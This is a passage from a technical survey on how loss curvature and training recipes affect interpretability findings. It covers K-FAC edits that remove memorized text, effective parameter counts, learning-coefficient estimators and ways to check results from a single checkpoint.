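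K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, which for cross-entropy loss equals the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. For each layer, it uses two matrices, A and G. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The "correct" next tokens used to compute g are sampled from the model's own predictions, so the calculation needs text but no labels.

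Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair gives a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, a matrix of the same size as W that turns the input pattern vⱼ into the output pattern uᵢ. K-FAC estimates the curvature along this component as λᵢμⱼ. The weight matrix is a weighted sum of all the components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

To edit the layer, Merullo and colleagues rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, which they call curvature mass. They keep just enough of the highest-ranked components to reach a chosen fraction of the total curvature mass, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

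They expect this to remove memorized text because curvature is averaged over examples. Suppose one memorized example has a curvature of 10,000 along a direction that no other example uses. In a sample of a million examples, it adds only 0.01 to the average curvature. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average 100 times higher. Content that is sharp for one example can therefore be flat for the dataset. The argument fails if a small group of examples is sharp enough, as with opposing signals, where 1% of the data can produce the largest curvature.

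### What the edit changed

Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, using about 20 million tokens to estimate curvature. They first compared memorized passages with ordinary text by measuring the activations entering layer 22's MLP, which processes each token separately. Activations were 23.1% stronger on memorized passages along the bottom half of the eigenvectors, and 26% stronger on ordinary text along the top tenth.

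They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. On a set of memorized passages from the training data, the share that the model completed exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotes, which were not used to tune the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

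Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Within mathematics, the edit mostly damaged arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy hardly changed on the most common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, but dropped by 78% on company CEOs, one of the rarest. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or whether exact calculation needs directions that few other tasks use.

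The test on image classifiers is cleaner because each memorized label has a known correct alternative. The researchers trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then edited its first and last MLPs. The edited model gave the wrong training label for 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of them, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

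A second edit, which removes the weakest singular vectors of the weight matrix and requires neither data nor curvature, makes the role of curvature less certain. On OLMo-2 7B, it cut recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotes, at about the same perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotes in a one-billion-parameter model (27.7% recitation against 39.6%) and in the vision transformer, where the singular-vector edit recovered 58.9% of the correct labels. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's strongest singular vectors may line up with the main patterns in its input, in which case both edits would keep similar components.

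### How the recipe can change the ranking

If a new training recipe multiplied every curvature in a layer by the same factor, the edit would not change, because the components would keep their order and their shares of the total. Uneven changes can change the edit. Suppose G has eigenvalues 10 and 1, A has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and the edit keeps 80% of the curvature mass.

| Component | Original curvature | All curvatures doubled | λ₁ lowered from 10 to 4 |
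|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Components kept | u₁v₁ᵀ and u₁v₂ᵀ | u₁v₁ᵀ and u₁v₂ᵀ | u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ |

Lowering one eigenvalue changes which component survives. The edge of stability can cause such a change because it limits only the largest few curvatures. Rescaling a single ReLU neuron can have the same effect, since it alters some entries of G and not others while leaving the network's function unchanged.

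Merullo and colleagues found direct evidence that how a network is trained affects the separation between memorized and ordinary images across the curvature spectrum. They trained vision transformers with weight decay between 0.05 and 0.6, keeping all other settings the same. The separation tended to grow with weight decay, and it jumped at around 0.3, the value in their main experiments.

Stronger weight decay may have led the networks to store the mislabeled images differently, in which case the curvature reflected a real change in the computation, not an artifact. But every network was trained on the same proportion of wrong labels, so a weak separation is poor evidence that a network memorized little.

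### The choice of layer and data

Some of the variation comes from choices that researchers make after training. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) computed the Fisher matrix of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it fit all the training data. They then projected one layer's weights at a time onto the top eigenvectors of that layer's Fisher matrix.

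In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the noise images rose together, so no cutoff could separate them. The exact calculation supports the link between flat directions and memorization, but only in some layers.

In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. For one of the last convolutional layers, the projection separated correct from incorrect labels well when they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labeled images. Including the mislabeled images weakened the separation, and it eliminated the separation when they ranked the directions of all layers together. The weights were the same whichever images they used, and someone studying an ordinary network would rarely know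 which examples to leave out.

### Counting the directions that affect behavior

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) study the flat end of the spectrum. A network is degenerate if its weights can move in some directions without changing the function it computes. They identify three causes: linearly dependent activations in a layer, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same examples.

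They count the directions that do matter using the behavioral loss, which compares a perturbed network's outputs with the original's. This has two advantages over the training loss. The behavioral loss is zero only if the two networks agree on every training input, whereas different functions can have the same training loss. The original weights are also always at a minimum of the behavioral loss, even if training stopped early.

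Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights with a behavioral loss below ε. The effective parameter count measures how quickly this volume grows with ε:

N_eff(ε) = 2 · d log V(ε) / d log ε

If the behavioral loss is quadratic in k directions and exactly flat in all others, V(ε) grows as ε^(k/2), so the effective parameter count is k, however large the curvatures in those k directions are. For small ε, the two-weight network has an effective parameter count of 1 both at a = b = 1, where the sharpness is 2, and at a = 10, b = 0.1, where the sharpness is 100.

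The stability threshold does not apply directly to this count, because flat directions are stable at any learning rate. The learning rate can still change the count by leading training to a different function, or to weights that implement the same function with more or less redundancy.

The training recipe can also affect the count through the loss scale ε. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the count at a chosen ε, instead of letting ε shrink to zero, because they want to ignore differences in behavior that are only noise left over from training. They illustrate why the scale matters with a single weight w and the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c, so the quadratic term dominates when ε is far below c⁴ and the quartic term dominates when it is far above. With c = 0.01, the crossover is near 10⁻⁸.

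| Loss scale ε | Dominant term | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | w⁴ | 0.50 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Neither | 0.67 |
| 10⁻¹² | c²w² | 1.00 |

The curvature at w = 0 is 0.0002 in every row. At a fixed scale, however, changing the curvature can change the count. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the count is about 1 if c is 0.01 and about ½ if c is 0.001.

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of ε open. One of their suggestions is to base it on the variation between networks trained from different random seeds. That variation may depend on the learning rate and batch size, so the appropriate ε could differ between networks trained with different settings.

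### The local learning coefficient

The effective parameter count adapts an older quantity, the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines using the ordinary loss. As ε goes to zero, the volume of weights near a minimum w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means more degeneracy. For example, a loss of w₁² + w₂² has a coefficient of 1, while w₁²w₂⁴ has a coefficient of ¼ because far more of the nearby weights have almost the same loss.

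In theory, the local learning coefficient is the same for any two minima related by a smooth, invertible change of weights, including the rescaling that makes sharpness ambiguous. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that rescaling did not affect their estimates either, as long as they adapted the estimator's step size to each weight.

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a large network, so the estimator samples weights around w* and measures how much the loss rises on average:

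λ̂ = nβ(average sampled loss − L(w*))

Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. Each step also pulls the weights back toward w* with strength γ.

A calculation for a quadratic loss shows which curvatures affect the estimate. A direction with curvature h contributes

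½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and γ = 1, the values that Lau and colleagues used for a ResNet18, the contributions are as follows.

| Curvature h | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| 0.000002 | 0.005 |

The estimate effectively counts the directions with curvature well above 0.0002, adding one half for each, so it is the same whether the learning rate caps the sharpness at 20 or 200. But if a training recipe halved all the curvatures, a direction at 0.0002 would contribute 0.16 instead of 0.24, and a network with millions of weights could have many such directions. A classifier that becomes more confident would also have lower curvature nearly everywhere, so its estimated coefficient could fall without much change in what it computes.

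### Testing the coefficient across recipes

Lau and colleagues varied the ResNet18's training settings one at a time, with five runs per setting. Higher learning rates (from 0.005 to 0.2), smaller batches (from 1,024 down to 16), higher momentum and a stronger penalty on large weights all lowered the estimated coefficient. Networks with lower coefficients generally had higher test accuracy, although most runs reached a training loss near zero.

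The estimated coefficient therefore depends on the training recipe, as sharpness does. The recipes also produced different functions, as the difference in accuracy shows, so the lower coefficients may be a sign of simpler functions. However, the true coefficients of a ResNet18 are unknown, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

Even that comparison can go wrong if the checkpoint is not at a minimum. At the edge of stability, the weights can oscillate across a valley, so a checkpoint's loss can be higher than the loss at the valley's center. The estimator subtracts this higher loss, and when nβ is about 4,600, an excess of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46. Lau and colleagues note that estimates can be negative when the weights are not near a minimum. Measuring changes in the network's behavior instead of its loss avoids this problem. *Estimating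 the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures volume using the KL divergence between the original network's predicted probabilities and those of a perturbed network, which is zero, its lowest possible value, at the original weights.

The sampler is a kind of gradient descent, so it has its own stability threshold. With a step size of s, its learning rate is snβ/2, and it becomes unstable at a sharpness of 4/(snβ). The ResNet18 experiments used s = 2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a threshold of about 4,300. Plain SGD at the lowest learning rate in those experiments caps sharpness at 400, so the sampler was stable for those runs. A network trained in a way that permits much higher sharpness could require a smaller step, and changing the step can change the estimate.

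In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers over a range of step sizes on deep linear networks, whose true learning coefficients are known. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged. Versions that rescale their steps, as RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range. In a small language model, plain SGLD could produce plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of error.

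Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. If one training recipe leads to more degenerate solutions than another, a sampler with this bias would exaggerate the difference between them.

Researchers can check for some of these problems by varying the step size and choosing a value from a range where the estimate stays constant, as *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes. But *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recommends giving the sampler a weak pull toward zero that matches the weight decay used in training. Two networks trained with different weight decay would then be measured with different estimators, which could account for part of any difference between their coefficients.

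### Decomposing weights with gradients

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues proposed for finding mechanisms in weight space, uses gradients rather than the Hessian. It trains a set of components that must add up to the network's weights. Only a few components should be needed to reproduce the output on any one input, and each should be simple, with few independent directions per layer. The method identifies which components an input needs by multiplying each one by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In tests on three toy models, it recovered the known mechanisms with small errors.

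The scale of the weights can still matter here, although the stability threshold and the sampler problems don't apply. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output is (b, a). If one component contains only a and the other only b, each has an attribution of ab, regardless of how the product is split between the weights. The other two conditions depend on the split, because they measure errors in the weights themselves and the sizes of the components' singular values. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore have different decompositions.

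### What a successful edit establishes

Behavioral tests are the best defense of curvature methods. If removing the flattest components stops a model from reciting text but leaves its reasoning intact, recitation in that model depended on those components more than reasoning did. This is true whatever made the components flat, including the learning rate.

The evidence is stronger when researchers predict the effect in advance. Merullo and colleagues found that the edit did more damage to tasks whose activations lined up more strongly with the low-curvature components. The edit also worked on quotes they had not used to design it. Bernstein and colleagues studied small transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in their prompts. Projecting the weights of one MLP onto its top eigenvectors improved performance on new tasks, closing about half the gap to the best checkpoint from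 earlier in training, but worsened performance on the memorized tasks. The same projection in an attention layer only made performance worse.

But the singular-vector edit worked about as well on OLMo-2 7B, so a successful edit does not show that curvature is the best way to find the components. The curvature ranking also did not locate the memorized text by itself. Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to remove, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where they did the work. The summary also says the edit can be heavy-handed, as the drop in arithmetic performance suggests.

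The edit may not have erased the text either. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring some of it back. When they changed the position of the prompts, the edited model exactly matched an average of 13.3 tokens of the memorized text, up from 6.6.

The language model results come from two sizes of OLMo-2, each trained with one recipe. They are good evidence about how those models recite text, but they do not show that the same model trained with another learning rate or optimizer would also keep its memorized text in the flattest components. The weight decay experiment gives a reason to doubt that it always would.

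## What one final checkpoint can show, and how to check it

Many researchers study a network from a single file of final weights. With the training data and the loss function, this file is enough to compute the Hessian, but it leaves out much of what determined the eigenvalues:

- the learning rate at the end of training, which sets the threshold, and the earlier rates, whose effects can persist
- the momentum and batch size, which determine which threshold applies
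- the optimizer's stored averages, without which nobody can compute Adam's preconditioned sharpness exactly
- the trend, since a sharpness of 205 could be a plateau at the threshold or one point on a rise that training cut short

A paper or configuration file often gives the first two. The other two require files that many developers do not publish.

### What open releases include

*Amuro and Char*, a 2024 study of how pre-training affects fine-tuning, noted that few large language models came with public intermediate checkpoints. Two families of open models provide many more of these checkpoints than most.

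The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The model card *pythia 70m* lists 154 intermediate checkpoints per model, and all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Those checkpoints contain only weights, but EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* adds Adam's running averages and the training configuration at each saved step of the one-billion-weight model. Anyone can use these to compute that model's preconditioned sharpness from its original optimizer state, or to continue its training. A similar repository, EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1*, covers the largest model, though a user has asked there about missing files.

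Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, released OLMo 2 with thousands of intermediate checkpoints, along with data, code and training logs. Its *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes an extra set from the start of one run. But Kalra and colleagues had no access to the 7B model's optimizer states. The documentation for OLMo-core, Ai2's training software, describes a function that saves weights and optimizer state together, but this doesn't show that Ai2 published the states.

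Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* quotes the developers of the newer Olmo 3 as releasing "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from all three of Olmo 3's training stages, including several late in each stage. Researchers can use checkpoints like these to compare curvature within a stage and across the transitions between stages.

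### The ratio of sharpness to its threshold

The easiest check is to divide the measured sharpness by the threshold for the optimizer that trained the network. The three runs below are invented, and all use full-batch gradient descent without momentum.

| Run | Learning rate | Threshold | Sharpness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 200 | 205 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.02 | 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| C | 0.001 | 2,000 | 205 | 0.10 |

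Network A is about twice as sharp as network B, which is what we would expect from their learning rates alone. A and B might still compute different functions, but the difference in sharpness is not evidence that they do.

Networks A and C have the same sharpness, but the cap can explain it only in A. Run C stayed far below its threshold, so its sharpness depends more on the data, the architecture, the starting weights and how long it trained. If all three runs had the same number of steps, C covered only a tenth as much training time as A. Lee and Lee found with ten optimizers that sharpness below the edge of stability depends heavily on training time, so C may be at an earlier stage.

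The ratio is reliable only if the information used to compute it is correct. If run A had used standard momentum of 0.9, its threshold would be 380 and its ratio 0.54. A ratio near 1 can also be a coincidence, for example if training stopped just as sharpness was falling past 2/η.

A low ratio can also reflect the training recipe. Small batches can hold full-batch sharpness below 2/η, and so can an earlier period at a higher learning rate. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Function* that weight decay can also sustain a plateau below this threshold. A high ratio does not mean that training was about to diverge, since Lee and Lee measured ratios of up to 21 in full-batch runs that kept training.

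With the optimizer state available, one more training step also gives the ratio that Lee and Lee based on curvature along the step. If the weights move by −ηu, where u is the update direction, this ratio is

1 + ΔL / (η∇L·u)

Here η∇L·u is how much the loss would fall if the slope were constant, and ΔL is how much it actually changed. If the predicted fall is 0.010 but the loss falls by only 0.002, the ratio is 0.8. A value near 0 means curvature hardly affected the step, and a value of 1 means it canceled the entire predicted fall. Lee and Lee tested this ratio only with full batches. With minibatches the ratio varies from step to step, so a single value means little.

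### Rebuilding Adam's averages

For Adam, calculating the ratio requires the preconditioned sharpness, which depends on ν, the running average of squared gradients. If the developers did not save ν, one can estimate it by keeping the weights fixed and computing gradients on fresh batches, as Kalra and colleagues did for OLMo-2.

When noise dominates the gradients, their average square is inversely proportional to the batch size. Batches 60 times smaller than the original ones, like those of Kalra and colleagues, would then make √ν about 7.7 times too large and the preconditioned sharpness about 7.7 times too small. A run exactly at its threshold would appear to have a ratio of 0.13. Averaging the gradients of several small batches before squaring them avoids this error.

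The history of the run also can't be recovered from the final weights alone. Suppose full-batch Adam trains the two-weight network and the output swings around its target with a typical error r. The preconditioned sharpness is then inversely proportional to r. If someone saves a checkpoint when the error is r/4, every gradient computed from it is a quarter of its typical size, and the preconditioned sharpness estimated from those gradients is four times too high.

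Pythia-1B offers a way to test such estimates, because one can rebuild its averages from fresh gradients and compare them with the stored ones.

### Rescaling the weights

This check requires no training. One changes the weights without changing the function, then repeats the analysis. In the two-weight network, for example, changing a = b = √10 to a = 10 and b = 1 raises the sharpness from 20 to 101.

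The same test applies to any interpretability result that uses curvature, such as a ranking of a layer's components. If the ranking changes under the test, it depends on how the network divides its computation between weights, not just on the function the network computes. The ranking could still be useful, since weight decay may lead most trained networks to divide their computation similarly. But a researcher comparing two networks would first need to rule out a difference in scaling.

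One can also search for the rescaling with the lowest sharpness. For a = 10 and b = 1, the lowest sharpness is 20, so about 80% of the original sharpness came from the imbalance between the weights.

If a sharpness ranking doesn't change under rescaling, that shows only that it is robust to the rescalings tested. For example, scaling an attention head's query matrix up and its key matrix down by the same factor tests one symmetry of the head, but not the many that mix the matrices' columns. The ranking could also still reflect the training recipe, which may have led training to a different function.

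To compare optimizers, *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses adaptive sharpness to compare finished networks and preconditioned sharpness to locate a run relative to its stability threshold. Raw sharpness mixes these two questions together. A rescaling-invariant measure such as adaptive sharpness is unsuitable for the second because rescaling the weights changes the stability of gradient descent.

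### Resuming training at another learning rate

If a run is at its threshold, lowering the learning rate should let sharpness rise again. Halving run A's rate to 0.005 would raise its threshold to 400. If its sharpness then climbed toward 400 while a copy that continued at 0.01 stayed near 200, the threshold had been limiting it. In run C, a lower rate should only slow any change in sharpness that was already under way.

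Cortesi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on networks that forecast how much the prices of large US stocks will fluctuate the next day. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon. They then continued training three copies of each finished network, starting from its saved optimizer state. One copy kept the original settings, one used a tenth of the learning rate, and one used twice the batch size. They compared the copies after the same number of passes through the data.

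For a simple fully connected network trained with SGD, the top eigenvalue was about 29 in the unchanged copy, 85 with the lower learning rate and 34 with the larger batches. The lower learning rate also reduced the training error further. In the other SGD networks, the lower rate raised the eigenvalue relative to the unchanged copy by a factor of 7.6 for a convolutional network, 2.8 for an LSTM (a network that reads its inputs in sequence) and 1.2 for a transformer. This is good evidence that the learning rate had limited curvature in the fully connected and convolutional networks. But sharpness rose by less than the tenfold increase in 2/η in every case, so the experiment does not confirm that sharpness settles at a level proportional to 1/η.

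The results for Adam and Muon were weaker and less consistent. A fully connected network trained with Muon even ended with lower curvature at the lower rate. Cortesi and colleagues measured only raw curvature for these optimizers, so a weak response does not rule out that something limited training.

The test can miss a cap that acted earlier in training. The earlier two-weight network with a target of 10 started near a fit with a sharpness of 25, and a learning rate of 0.09 forced it to a flatter fit at 21.2. Once the network fits its example perfectly, the gradient is zero, so lowering the rate has no effect. Raising the rate to 0.098 is more revealing because it lowers the threshold to 20.4, below the fit's sharpness. The fit becomes unstable, and any small error will grow until the weights reach a flatter fit.

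The test can also give a false positive. A smaller learning rate reduces the swings around the center of a valley, where the curvature may differ from the curvature farther out. Cortesi and colleagues conclude that their fully connected SGD network had not settled into a minimum, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not prove it because of this possibility. Resuming Adam without its saved averages adds another disturbance, since it has to rebuild them while the weights move. Every copy, including the unchanged one, should restart the same way.

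Most importantly, resumed training can change the function. Cortesi and colleagues resumed training two copies of the fully connected SGD network, one at the original learning rate and one at a lower rate. On new data, the two copies' predictions typically differed by 0.055, and the predictions of the copy at the original rate had moved 0.043 from the starting network's. The typical forecast error on the same scale was 0.627. A rise in sharpness after resuming is still evidence of a cap, but the sharper network computes a different function from the original.

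*Training, learning and inference* (2026) uses another control that would help here. It replays exact saved states of small language models, including Adam's averages, with updates paused. Separate replays change only the gradient-clipping threshold, which caps unusually large gradients. If a similarly minor change moved sharpness as much as a new learning rate did, the response would not be specific to the learning rate.

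### Comparing several checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints from the same run takes little compute if the developers published them, but much more if they didn't. If the ratio of sharpness to the stability threshold stays near 1 while the learning rate changes, the training recipe probably determines the sharpness. If sharpness rises while the ratio stays far below 1, the threshold is unlikely to explain the rise. For schedules that end at a learning rate of zero, an earlier checkpoint is also more useful than the final one because its threshold is finite.

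Such a comparison can also show whether a mechanism still matters by the end of training. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability should study training as well as finished models, gives two contrasting examples. Induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns, formed as the model became better at learning from its prompt. Later studies of this link at other stages of training and in other settings found that models can come to rely less on these heads. Researchers had also interpreted finished networks using neurons that respond selectively to one class of input, but these neurons turned out to be a remnant of early training.

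Checkpoints from the middle of a long run are poor substitutes for finished short runs. *EvoLM* (2025) compared language models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, with checkpoints taken after the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. The intermediate checkpoints consistently performed worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. They had been trained on as much text, but their learning rates had not finished decaying. That unfinished decay could also cause a difference in curvature between two such models.

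Training states with similar summary numbers can still differ. *Training, learning and inference* matched states from 13 runs by loss, accuracy, training step and other measures, and found pairs whose abilities later developed differently. Two checkpoints with the same loss and sharpness may likewise behave differently if training continues.

### Retraining with another optimizer

A check that takes more compute is to train the same architecture on the same data with another optimizer, stop at the same training loss, and compare outputs as well as curvature. If the outputs match closely but the sharpness differs, we can infer little about the function from the difference in sharpness. If the outputs also differ, the change in sharpness could come from the function, from how the weights implement it, or both.

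Networks with almost the same test error can make different predictions, so their outputs need a separate comparison. Cortesi and colleagues retrained each architecture with all three optimizers from the same three sets of initial weights, using the same data in the same order. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer altered the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as changing the initial weights did. The fully connected networks trained with SGD and Adam had test errors about 0.00002 apart, but their predictions typically differed by 0.059.

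The networks also used their inputs differently. Cortesi and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output, to compare which past days mattered most. LSTMs trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave weight to a band of days further back. An explanation of one network would therefore not apply to the other, even though they forecast about equally well. Volatility on nearby days is strongly correlated, so SHAP can divide the credit between those days in more than one reasonable way. This makes the differences in predictions stronger evidence than the differences in attributions.

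This experiment matched test error, not training loss. The fully connected network had a training error about 2% higher with Adam than with SGD, which could by itself affect a comparison of curvature. Matching the loss exactly would not make the networks compute the same function. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified classifier, Adam and Muon can reach the same loss with different margins.

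The choice of optimizer can also change the mechanism an interpretability researcher would find. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers on several related tasks, each a different skip around a cycle. With squared error, SGD appeared to learn a representation shared across the tasks, while Muon and Adam did not. The paper suggests that Muon activates all the attention heads at once, so different heads learn different skips. With cross-entropy, neither SGD nor Muon appeared to learn a shared representation, so the result also depends on the loss.

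Training with several random seeds does not replace this check. In another set of experiments, Cortesi and colleagues trained each network 13 times. Predictions from fully connected networks trained with Muon differed from one another by only 0.012 on average, but differed from those of networks trained with Adam by 0.054. A researcher who had only the Muon runs would see nearly the same function in every run and could easily attribute it to the data, when part of it came from the optimizer.

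### Removing the proposed mechanism

An ablation, which removes a proposed mechanism and measures what changes, tests the interpretation more directly than any measurement of curvature, and it takes little compute on one checkpoint. Suppose the sharpest directions in a layer seem to store a certain fact. If removing them makes the network lose that fact and little else, those directions matter for the fact, even if the learning rate set their curvature.

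A drop in performance alone is weaker evidence, because removing any sharp direction is likely to damage the network. The test needs a comparison with other directions whose removal raises the overall loss by the same amount, and inputs that were not used to choose the directions. Even a selective effect can understate a mechanism's importance if another part of the network compensates for its removal.

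To test whether the mechanism depends on the training recipe, a researcher has to repeat the whole search and ablation in networks trained with other optimizers, then compare the effects. Removing the same numbered neurons or eigenvectors from each network would not be a fair test, because another network may store the fact elsewhere. If the sharpest directions hold the fact in every network, the link between curvature and the fact is unlikely to be an artifact of one recipe. If they hold it only in networks trained with SGD, the original finding is still correct for those networks, but sharpness would be an unreliable guide to where a network trained with Adam stores the fact.
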